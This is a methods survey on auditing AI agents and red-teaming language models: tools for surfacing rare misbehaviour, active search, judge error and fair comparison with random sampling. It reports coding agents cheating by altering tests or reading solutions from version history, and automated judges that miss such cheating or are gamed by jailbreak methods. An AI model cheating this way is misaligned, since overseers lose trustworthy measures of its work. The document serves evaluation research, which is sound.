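In the airline test, a program could detect failures by comparing the agent's actions and the final bookings with a reference answer. Many kinds of misbehaviour have no such check, and an automated judge may not recognise a new kind. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked up the solution in a project's version history. The model called the action routine until the researchers told it about this form of cheating.

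Hodoscope, their tool, helps a person find such behaviour by showing how one group of runs differs from others. The groups may be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each action in two lines, leaving out details specific to the project.
2. The tool uses embeddings of the summaries to place the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
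3. For each point on the map, the tool subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of the chosen group's actions.
4. The reviewer first sees the action where this difference is largest. The tool then chooses each further action by multiplying a weight based on the difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen.

The multiplication favours actions that are typical of the group but unlike those the reviewer has already seen.

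In three sets of coding-agent runs, Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, cheating meant altering the tests, and on Commit0 and SWE-bench it meant using the version history. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
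|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within the group only | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread over the map only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that were cheating* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

The comparison with other groups mattered most on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest. Zhong and colleagues report that selecting for diversity alone did worse than random choice on two of the three sets and had a worse average position on all three, probably because it selects isolated, odd actions, while the cheating formed clusters. Diversity therefore helped only when combined with a signal of where problems might be.

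The tool also found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Summarising and embedding 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action, which is trivial compared with the cost of a reviewer's time.

The positions in the table assume that the reviewer already knows which group to examine. On Commit0, a reviewer without that knowledge might have to read a few actions from each of 15 models. Hodoscope's advantage over random choice is also smaller after the first hit, partly because Hodoscope is designed to move on to other behaviour. Among the first 20 actions on Commit0, it showed 5.6 cases of cheating on average, compared with 3.3 for random choice. If every group misbehaves equally often, comparing the groups reveals nothing.

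Hodoscope fixes its order in advance and does not adjust it in response to the reviewer's verdicts. An active search could use the density difference as a starting estimate and update it after each verdict.

### Searching an agent's likely runs

Hodoscope works on runs that have already happened. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOA, a method that instead searches the runs an agent could produce from one prompt. BOA treats these runs as a tree whose branches are possible continuations of the text, extended four tokens at a time. When a branch contains a complete tool call, a test environment carries it out and returns the result, and the search continues from there.

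Within each turn, BOA first explores a variety of early branches and then follows those that a judge rates as least safe. It drops branches that are too unlikely. Any long text has a tiny probability, so the cut-off is relative: a run must be at least a chosen fraction as likely as a typical run of the same length. The safety score is defined as

total probability of the safe runs within the cut-off / total probability of all runs within the cut-off

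The researchers tested BOA on 72 prompts with four open models. The usual evaluation runs the agent once per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. BOA found unsafe runs for some prompts that this evaluation had labelled safe. Even on prompts where all four models had passed, Llama 3.1 70B averaged a score of 0.88 instead of 1.

In the experiments, however, the reported score is the share of explored runs that were safe, not weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the search finds two safe runs with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and one unsafe run with a probability of 0.1. The definition gives a score of 0.9, but the share of safe runs is 0.67. Because BOA's search favours unsafe branches, this share can make an agent look more dangerous than it is. Importance sampling, described earlier, is better suited to estimating a failure probability.

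The average search took 122 to 358 seconds per prompt on Nvidia H100 processors and generated 1,100 to 92,900 tokens, depending on the model. The highest figures were for Llama 3.1 8B, which often made invalid tool calls and tried again. Lin and colleagues equate the token use for most models to only 10 to 20 ordinary samples. But they compared BOA with a single run, and 10 to 20 random runs would also have found some failures that a single run missed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that searching beats sampling when both use the same number of tokens.

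BOA also needs the model's token probabilities and an environment that can return to an earlier state after a tool call. Developers testing their own agents in a simulation can meet both conditions more easily than outside auditors of a commercial product can.

### Finding a set number of failures

An auditor may need a fixed number of confirmed failures, say 20 to show a developer, and want to read as few records as possible. *Cost effective active search* (Jiang, Moseley and Garnett, 2019) addresses this version of the problem. "Cost" here means the number of tests, with every test counted equally.

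If the search still needs r targets, the expected number of tests when it starts with item x is

1 + p(x) × (tests still needed for r − 1 targets after a hit) + (1 − p(x)) × (tests still needed for r targets after a miss)

The policy chooses the item with the lowest value. Like ENS, it simplifies the later terms. It assumes that probabilities stop changing after the next result, then adds up the highest ones until they reach the number of targets needed. Suppose it needs two more targets and the highest probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first three add up to 1.9, and the missing 0.1 is a quarter of the fourth, so the estimate is 3.25 tests.

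On nine drug searches, the policy needed 56 tests on average to find 50 active compounds, while the greedy policy needed 216. For 200 compounds, the averages were 255 and 587. These gains are much larger than the 5% to 8% that ENS achieved over greedy in the fixed-budget drug searches. One reason may be that greedy sometimes exhausts a cluster and then searches almost at random for the next one. A fixed budget limits how long this can last, but here the search continues until it has found enough targets. On the metallic-glass data, where greedy rarely gets stuck, the saving was only about 8%.

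The policy worked best when it planned for only the next 20 targets, even when it had to find 200. One reason Jiang and colleagues give is the risk, discussed earlier, of planning far ahead with an inaccurate surrogate. They picked the 20-target setting after seeing the results, but the other settings also beat the greedy policy on the drug data.

For agent audits, a tester could replace the 1 in the formula with the expected dollar cost of running the scenario and reading its record, and estimate the later costs in dollars too. None of the studies described here tested this version. Agents forecast their own costs badly, so the average cost of earlier runs on similar scenarios is probably a better guide than an agent's forecast.

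### A cheap judge and a human reviewer

If an automated judge can screen some of the records, the tester must decide which records the judge should read and which a human reviewer should read. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search*, introduced earlier, describes a method for planning both choices together. In an audit, the judge would screen k records while the reviewer reads one, and only failures that the reviewer confirms would count towards the total.

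The surrogate treats a judge's label as weaker evidence than a reviewer's, and learns how much weight to give it by comparing past results. To choose the next query, the policy plans a final batch of records for the reviewer, made up of those most likely to contain failures. It then asks whether a judge's label could change that batch. If p\* is the lowest probability in the batch, the value of having the judge read another record x is

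E[ max(p(x | judge's label) − p\*, 0) ]

Suppose p\* is 0.30 and a record outside the batch has a 20% chance of containing a failure. If the judge flags it, the probability rises to 60%, and if not, it falls to 5%. These numbers imply that the judge flags it about 27% of the time, so the value of judging it is 0.27 × (0.60 − 0.30), or about 0.08. Judging a record that would stay below 30% even after a flag has no value, so the judge is used on records that a flag could move into the reviewer's queue.

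The researchers simulated the fast test by adding errors to the drug and metallic-glass labels. The table shows the average number of targets found with 300 slow tests and five fast tests for each slow one. The simple rule uses the fast test on the most uncertain items and the slow test on the most promising ones.

| Data | Wrong flags | ENS, slow test only | Simple rule | Multifidelity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
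| Drugs, ECFP4 | 10% | 218 | 237 | 250 |
| Drugs, ECFP4 | 30% | 213 | 209 | 230 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 10% | 197 | 211 | 243 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 30% | 186 | 202 | 221 |
| Metallic glasses | 10% | 279 | 287 | 294 |
| Metallic glasses | 30% | 278 | 280 | 286 |

The multifidelity policy found between 3% and 23% more targets than ENS did with the slow test alone. But adding a fast test doesn't always help. With 30% wrong flags on the ECFP4 data, the simple rule did slightly worse than ignoring the fast test, although the difference could be due to chance.

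A real judge could be much less reliable than the simulated cheap test. Suppose 50 of 10,000 records contain a serious failure. In the 30% condition, the cheap test would flag 35 of them and 15 harmless records. A judge that catches 90% of the failures but flags 5% of harmless records would flag 45 failures and about 500 harmless records, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. The simulated errors were also random, while a real judge's errors might cluster, as when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to recognise a form of cheating.

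A weak signal can help an auditor decide which conversations to read. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, and it has AI judges examine them. An auditor could add human review as a third level, since the multifidelity method can handle several quick tests of different quality.

The method assumes that the slow test is always right, but human reviewers disagree about long records. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators looking for the step that caused an agent's failure chose exactly the same step only 40% of the time. Agreement was much higher in *Failure as a Process* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people independently checked each failed run. But both started from the same draft, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. An auditor could have a second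 person review some records without seeing the judge's label, starting with the failures that would matter most if they were real.

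## Judge errors, biased rates and fair comparison with random sampling

In a large search, an automated judge labels most of the outputs and so makes most of the labelling errors, although human reviewers make some too. These errors do more damage in an adaptive search than in a random one, because an adaptive search sends more queries to areas where the judge has labelled outputs harmful, even when the labels are wrong.

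### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

In pool A, 50 of 5,000 prompts fail one time in ten. If the judge also labels every reply to five harmless prompts as harmful, perhaps because they ask about the history of poisons, a tester who sends 2,000 random queries gets about two real hits and two false ones. A search that counts every harmful output does much worse. Once it reaches one of the five prompts, every query there counts as a hit, so the estimated failure probability for that prompt rises towards 100%. The estimate for a prompt that really fails falls back towards 10%. The search therefore sends nearly all its remaining queries to the harmless prompt.

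Counting each failing prompt once limits false finds to five, plus any similar prompts whose replies the judge also mislabels. The surrogate will steer the search towards those similar prompts. Random errors do less harm because a second query usually reveals them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers tested five attack methods on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, the method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correcting for false positives. Human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the methods refined their prompts, so the methods may partly have been optimising for the judge's errors.

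A lax judge can inflate the measured success rate even without any search. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and found a success rate of 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 50% using a stricter judge, and 42% in an informal manual review.

### False failures from repeated draws

Even a very accurate judge produces many false failures if the tester draws enough outputs. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, at random. After 150 draws, the chance that a harmless prompt has at least one flag is

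1 − 0.999^150 = 14%

In a pool of 5,000 harmless prompts, about 700 would appear to fail. One draw per prompt would have produced about five false failures.

In the test by Broadwater and Broadwater, 16.0% of Qwen's initially clean prompts and 3.8% of Gemma's failed within 150 draws, according to a judge that agreed with a human 80% of the time. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate, f, were the same for every prompt. Even if all of Gemma's later failures were false, f would be only 0.026%, from 1 − (1 − f)^150 = 0.038. The same calculation for Qwen gives 0.12%, so a uniform error rate of that size could in principle explain all of Qwen's later failures.

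Judge errors that cluster on particular prompts could explain why the surrogate predicted failures, whereas uniform errors could not, because they would fall evenly across its ranking. The human who checked 200 of the outputs disagreed with 17 of the judge's 90 failure labels, or 19%. If that share holds for Gemma, where the judge flagged 0.63% of outputs, then about 0.12% of all outputs carry a false flag. Spread evenly, those flags would have hit about 16% of the clean prompts, four times as many as actually failed. The false flags therefore probably cluster on a limited number of prompts, which is the pattern that misleads an adaptive search. Because the same judge labelled both the training data and the later outputs, some of the surrogate's lift may come from predicting the judge's mistakes.

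### Confirming failures with a second judge

Having a second judge check every flagged output reduces false positives. If it wrongly confirms 5% of the first judge's false flags, the combined false-positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the share of harmless prompts that appear to fail after 150 draws falls from 14% to 0.7%. The second judge adds little compute because it reads only flagged outputs, but it also rejects some real failures. If the first judge catches 76% of them and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 68%.

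This assumes that the second judge's errors are largely independent of the first's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on 2,746 flagged outputs, half of which humans had labelled harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Because one judge had already flagged every output, the sample contained no easy refusals, so the result understates how well the judges do on ordinary outputs. It is still relevant here because the second judge's job is to separate real flags from false ones. The judges also shared mistakes. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the others got wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected these errors.

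*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as a success only if several independent calls to the same judge all return a harmful verdict. This removes flags caused by randomness in the judge, but not those caused by the judge consistently misclassifying a certain kind of reply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are real and the errors are independent, a request with one flagged output has a 30% chance of having truly succeeded, and a request with five has an 83% chance. This method fails when the judge's errors all come from the same misreading.

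Human review is the safest check, but it takes longer the more hits a search finds. Reviewing 200 hits at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. A tester without that much time can review a random sample of hits from each method and multiply the method's total by the share of its sample that was real. Suppose random choice finds 20 hits, of which 80% are real, and an adaptive search finds 200, of which 30% are real. That leaves 16 real hits for random choice and 60 for the adaptive search, so the apparent lift is 10 but the real lift is 3.75.

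### Recovering a harm rate from chosen queries

The hit rate of an adaptive search would not estimate how often harm occurs even with a perfect judge, because the search prefers risky prompts. A tester can correct for this by giving each result a weight of one over the chance that its prompt had of being chosen:

estimated harm rate = (1/N) × sum of result / chance of selection

Here N is the number of prompts in the pool, the sum runs over the queried prompts, and a result is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise.

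Suppose a pool contains 100 suspicious prompts and 900 ordinary ones. The tester queries a random half of the suspicious prompts and a random tenth of the ordinary ones, and gets ten harmful outputs from the first group and one from the second. The raw hit rate is 11/140, or 7.9%. To estimate the rate for the whole pool, the tester counts each queried suspicious prompt as two prompts and each queried ordinary one as ten, which gives (10 × 2 + 1 × 10)/1,000, or 3.0%. This estimate can be imprecise even though the weighting is correct, because the single ordinary hit supplies a third of it. Without that hit, the estimate would be 2.0%.

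No weighting can correct the bias from a purely greedy search. The search gives every prompt except the one it ranks highest a zero chance of selection, so there is no data to weight for the prompts it never tries.

### Active testing

In an adaptive search the chances of selection change after every result, and the pool shrinks as the tester uses up prompts. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, deal with both by drawing each item at random from chances that a surrogate sets, then applying a correction that some of the same researchers had derived in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). With a budget of M queries, the estimate is the average of v × result, where the weight of the m-th query is

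v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

and q is the chance with which the tester chose that prompt from the N − m + 1 still available.

With 5,000 prompts and 2,000 queries, the first prompt chosen gets a weight of 0.70 if it was twice as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling, and 1.60 if it was half as likely. For the last query, these weights are 0.50 and 2. If every choice is uniform, all the weights equal 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. The estimate is correct on average whatever the surrogate predicts, though a poor surrogate makes it less precise.

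The best probabilities for picking prompts differ between estimation and search. For estimation, when a prompt's yes/no result varies from draw to draw, the probability of picking it should be roughly proportional to the square root of its failure probability. A prompt that fails 4% of the time should be only twice as likely to be picked as one that fails 1% of the time, whereas a greedy search would always pick the first.

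Results on language models are mixed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* used the sequential correction to estimate the loss of Llama 2 models on text-classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. This lowered the estimation error by 32% on average compared with random sampling. The surrogate could be a tenth of the target's size and needed no updating during the test.

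One failure of active testing closely parallels judge error. On a set of film-review sentences, active testing with the larger surrogate evaluated the larger model poorly. Of the 45 sentences on which the model's loss was highest, 75% had wrong labels. The problem disappeared once the researchers removed the 136 sentences with the highest losses. The smaller surrogate had worked well on the same data, even with the wrong labels included.

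*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that when models wrote free-form answers to exam questions, two versions of the sequential correction failed to beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the target. Those questions had a small chance of selection and therefore a large weight, so they dominated the estimate when they were selected.

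The paper's alternative divides the pool into five groups according to how much the surrogate's answers differ in meaning, then samples at random within each group. It reduced the squared error by up to 28% and saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average. With the paper's settings, the number of labels per question stays fairly even across groups, with the highest rate at most five-thirds of the lowest. Neither of these studies estimated how often a model produces harmful outputs, which are usually much rarer than wrong answers.

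### Keeping some queries random

Large weights are also the main reason to leave part of the choice to chance. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, mix the surrogate's chances with uniform ones:

chance = (1 − ε) × surrogate's chance + ε / prompts remaining

Suppose the surrogate gives a prompt a thousandth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, the tester chooses it first, and the output is harmful. The output's weight is about 600, so with 2,000 queries it adds 30 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. With ε = 0.1, every prompt keeps at least a tenth of its uniform chance, so no weight can exceed 10 and no single output can add more than half a percentage point.

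A tester whose main aim is to find failures can more simply set aside 200 of the 2,000 queries for prompts drawn at random. These prompts give an unbiased harm rate without weighting and the baseline needed to calculate the lift. They can also reveal failures where the surrogate predicts none. If none of the 200 causes a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the average failure probability is below 1.5%. With fewer queries left, the search finds about a tenth fewer failures.

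### Correcting the judge's rate with human labels

None of these weights corrects the judge. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, present software for a method that does, by combining many automated labels with a few human ones:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the checked outputs

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 outputs, and a person reads 200 of them chosen at random. The judge flagged 12 of the 200, but the person finds ten harmful, including two that the judge missed. The judge's rate on the 200 was one percentage point too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 4%. If the person checks some kinds of output more often than others, the correction weights each difference between judge and person by one over that output's chance of selection, as before.

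When human labels are used to correct a judge's errors, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In simulations by Martinon and colleagues, 500 human labels and 1,000 judge labels together gave about the same precision as 1,100 human labels when the correlation between the two kinds was 0.9, but no more than the 500 human labels alone when it was 0.1. The simulated rate was 55%, however, and rare errors are harder to correct. If the judge misses harm in one output per 1,000, a person who reads 200 random outputs has an 82% chance of seeing none of the misses, in which case the correction will leave them out.

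Such misses can matter more than false flags, because a judge passes nearly all outputs when harm is rare. In Broadwater and Broadwater's check, the judge had passed 110 outputs, and the human called 23 of them failures. If those 110 were typical of passed outputs, more than a fifth of all outputs would be failures, rather than the reported 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma. They probably were not typical, since the judge had flagged 45% of the sample, a far higher share than it flagged among all outputs. A human check of a random sample of passed outputs would show how often the judge misses failures.

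### What a fair comparison needs

Some red-teaming studies compare one method's success rate after a single attempt with another's after many. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to calling a treatment better because its two-year survival rate exceeded another's three-year rate. Two search methods should therefore be tested on the same pool, with the same settings, definition of a hit and judge. Since a judge's accuracy depends on its underlying model, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) runs five of the six evaluation methods it compares on one shared model.

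The methods should also have the same total budget, including pilot queries, surrogate training and prompt writing. For example, the 2.4-fold gain from Thompson sampling in Horal and colleagues' test of Claude leaves out the 200 conversations spent on probing. If the probing conversations succeeded as often as those under equal allocation, the gain over all 400 conversations was about 1.7-fold.

Random choice is a weak baseline if it concentrates queries on too few prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their ranking with randomly chosen prompts that also received 150 draws each. For Qwen, the ranking found 201 new failing prompts, while random choice would have found 79. But the same 73,950 outputs could instead have provided 15 more draws for every clean prompt. Interpolating between the counts at five and 150 draws suggests that this would have found roughly 300 without any ranking.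 The ranking still contains useful information, but a tester would do better to spread the draws across more prompts and give higher-ranked prompts a larger share.

A comparison should include the best simple methods: an even spread of queries, a fixed ranking from an existing classifier, a neighbour rule and a greedy search. Without the greedy search, nobody can tell whether a gain came from adapting or from planning ahead. The comparison should report the number of distinct failures each method finds separately from its total hits.

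Results at a single budget can also be misleading. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury found a 3.5-fold gain with 50 runs, but only a 1.2-fold gain with 700.

The largest possible lift is 1 divided by the prevalence, so a perfect search has a lift of 100 when 1% of items are targets but only 2.4 when 42% are. The limit is even lower when targets run out before the budget does, or when even the worst prompt produces a failure only some of the time. A more comparable measure is the share of the possible improvement over random choice, which was 29% for Qwen and 10% for Gemma with Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking, although the two lifts, 2.54 and 1.87, look fairly similar.

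### The main comparisons

The table gives each gain as a ratio. The last column compares the adaptive method with the strongest simpler method in the same test, if the test included one.

| Study and target | Prevalence, or hit rate under random choice | Budget | Gain over random or equal choice | Gain over simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: active compounds | under 1.5% | 500 tests | over 30 | 1.05 (greedy) |
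| Lee and colleagues: offensive replies, Bloom pool | 0.8% | 20,000 queries | 13 | 1.3 (fixed ranking) |
| Zymet and colleagues: harmful replies, Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 10,000 queries | 5.1 in hits, 1.2 in distinct requests | – |
| Horal and colleagues: harmful replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 200 conversations, after 200 for probing | 2.4 | 1.2 (epsilon-greedy) |
| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*: requests that succeed, GPT-5.2 | 19% | 5 attempts per request | 3.4 | 1.01 (historical order) |
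| Broadwater and Broadwater: failures missed by five draws, Qwen | 16.0% | a tenth of prompts, 150 draws each | 2.5 | 1.06 (neighbours) |
| Huang and colleagues: wrong answers in mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0% | 100 questions | 4.3 | – |
| Shi and colleagues: large errors of a world model | 10.9% of searches | 64 queries | 5.0 | 1.3 (UCB) |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury: failed agent runs, weighted by impact | 42% of runs | 50 runs | 3.5 | 1.05 (impact × failure rate) |

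The rows cannot be used to rank the methods. The drug search differs from the others because one test settles each compound. Four other rows each use a different unit: requests that succeed within five attempts, prompts that fail at least once in 150 draws, searches that find a large error, and failures weighted by impact. The remaining four count hits per query, but with different judges and very different prevalences, and one of them counts wrong answers instead of harm. Huang and colleagues also report failure rates two to five times those of other methods in which a language model writes the questions. That figure belongs in a separate table, because those methods do not search a fixed pool.

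In each row, the last column is more informative than the one before it. Adaptive methods beat random choice by wide margins, but their advantage over the best simple method ranges from 1% to about 35%. A tester can therefore get much of the benefit by using a sensible fixed ranking or a greedy rule.

### The missing test of nonmyopic search

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of ENS, or any other nonmyopic active-search policy, on harmful outputs from language models. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), the closest work, uses "active search" for a different problem, which is to find a single answer that passes a check while using as few total resources as possible to generate, score and check candidates. The search stops at the first success, so learning where further successes might be would not help it.

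A replay experiment could fill this gap without new queries to a model. Broadwater and Broadwater's data contain 150 labelled outputs for each of 5,694 prompts and two models. Each query would reveal the next recorded output for the chosen prompt, as in Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's replays. Every policy should use the same shuffled order of outputs, so that differences in luck largely cancel out. Gemma would be the harder test because its failures are rarer.

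To handle random outputs, ENS would have to keep a prompt in the pool after a harmless reply, so the imagined final batch may include several draws on the same prompt. If each failing prompt counts once, the second draw is worth the probability that the first output is harmless and the second harmful. With a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior, the first draw is worth 5% and the second 0.95 × 3.3%, or 3.2%. ENS would add up the largest such values for the remaining queries under each possible result of the next query, harmful or harmless.

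The policies to compare are even spreading, a fixed ranking by a safety classifier, greedy search, two-step lookahead, Thompson sampling and ENS. All the adaptive policies should use the same surrogate and start without a known failure. Budgets of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries would show when planning starts to help, and stopping some of the 2,000-query searches at 1,000 would show how much planning for queries that never happen hurts the results. For each policy, the researchers should report distinct failing prompts, total harmful outputs and kinds of failure. A person should also label a random sample of each policy's hits without knowing which policy found them.

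Repeating the replay with the embeddings shuffled among the prompts would be an especially useful control. Similarity would then carry no information, so any remaining lead of ENS over greedy search could not come from learning which prompts fail together. The control would also show how much worse ENS performs when its surrogate is wrong.

One policy's advantage over another may be small. In the drug searches, ENS beat greedy by about 5% with one of the fingerprints. If greedy found 100 failing prompts and the difference between the two policies varied by about ten from one replay to the next, 100 replays would measure the average difference to within about two prompts, enough to detect a lead of five. But replays of one dataset measure only the random variation between replays. Testing whether the result holds elsewhere would require several models and more than one pool of prompts. Collecting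 50 outputs for each of 5,000 prompts under four settings would produce a million outputs. Judging them would cost about $1,000 at a tenth of a cent per label. The dataset would also allow the first test of searching over prompts and settings together.
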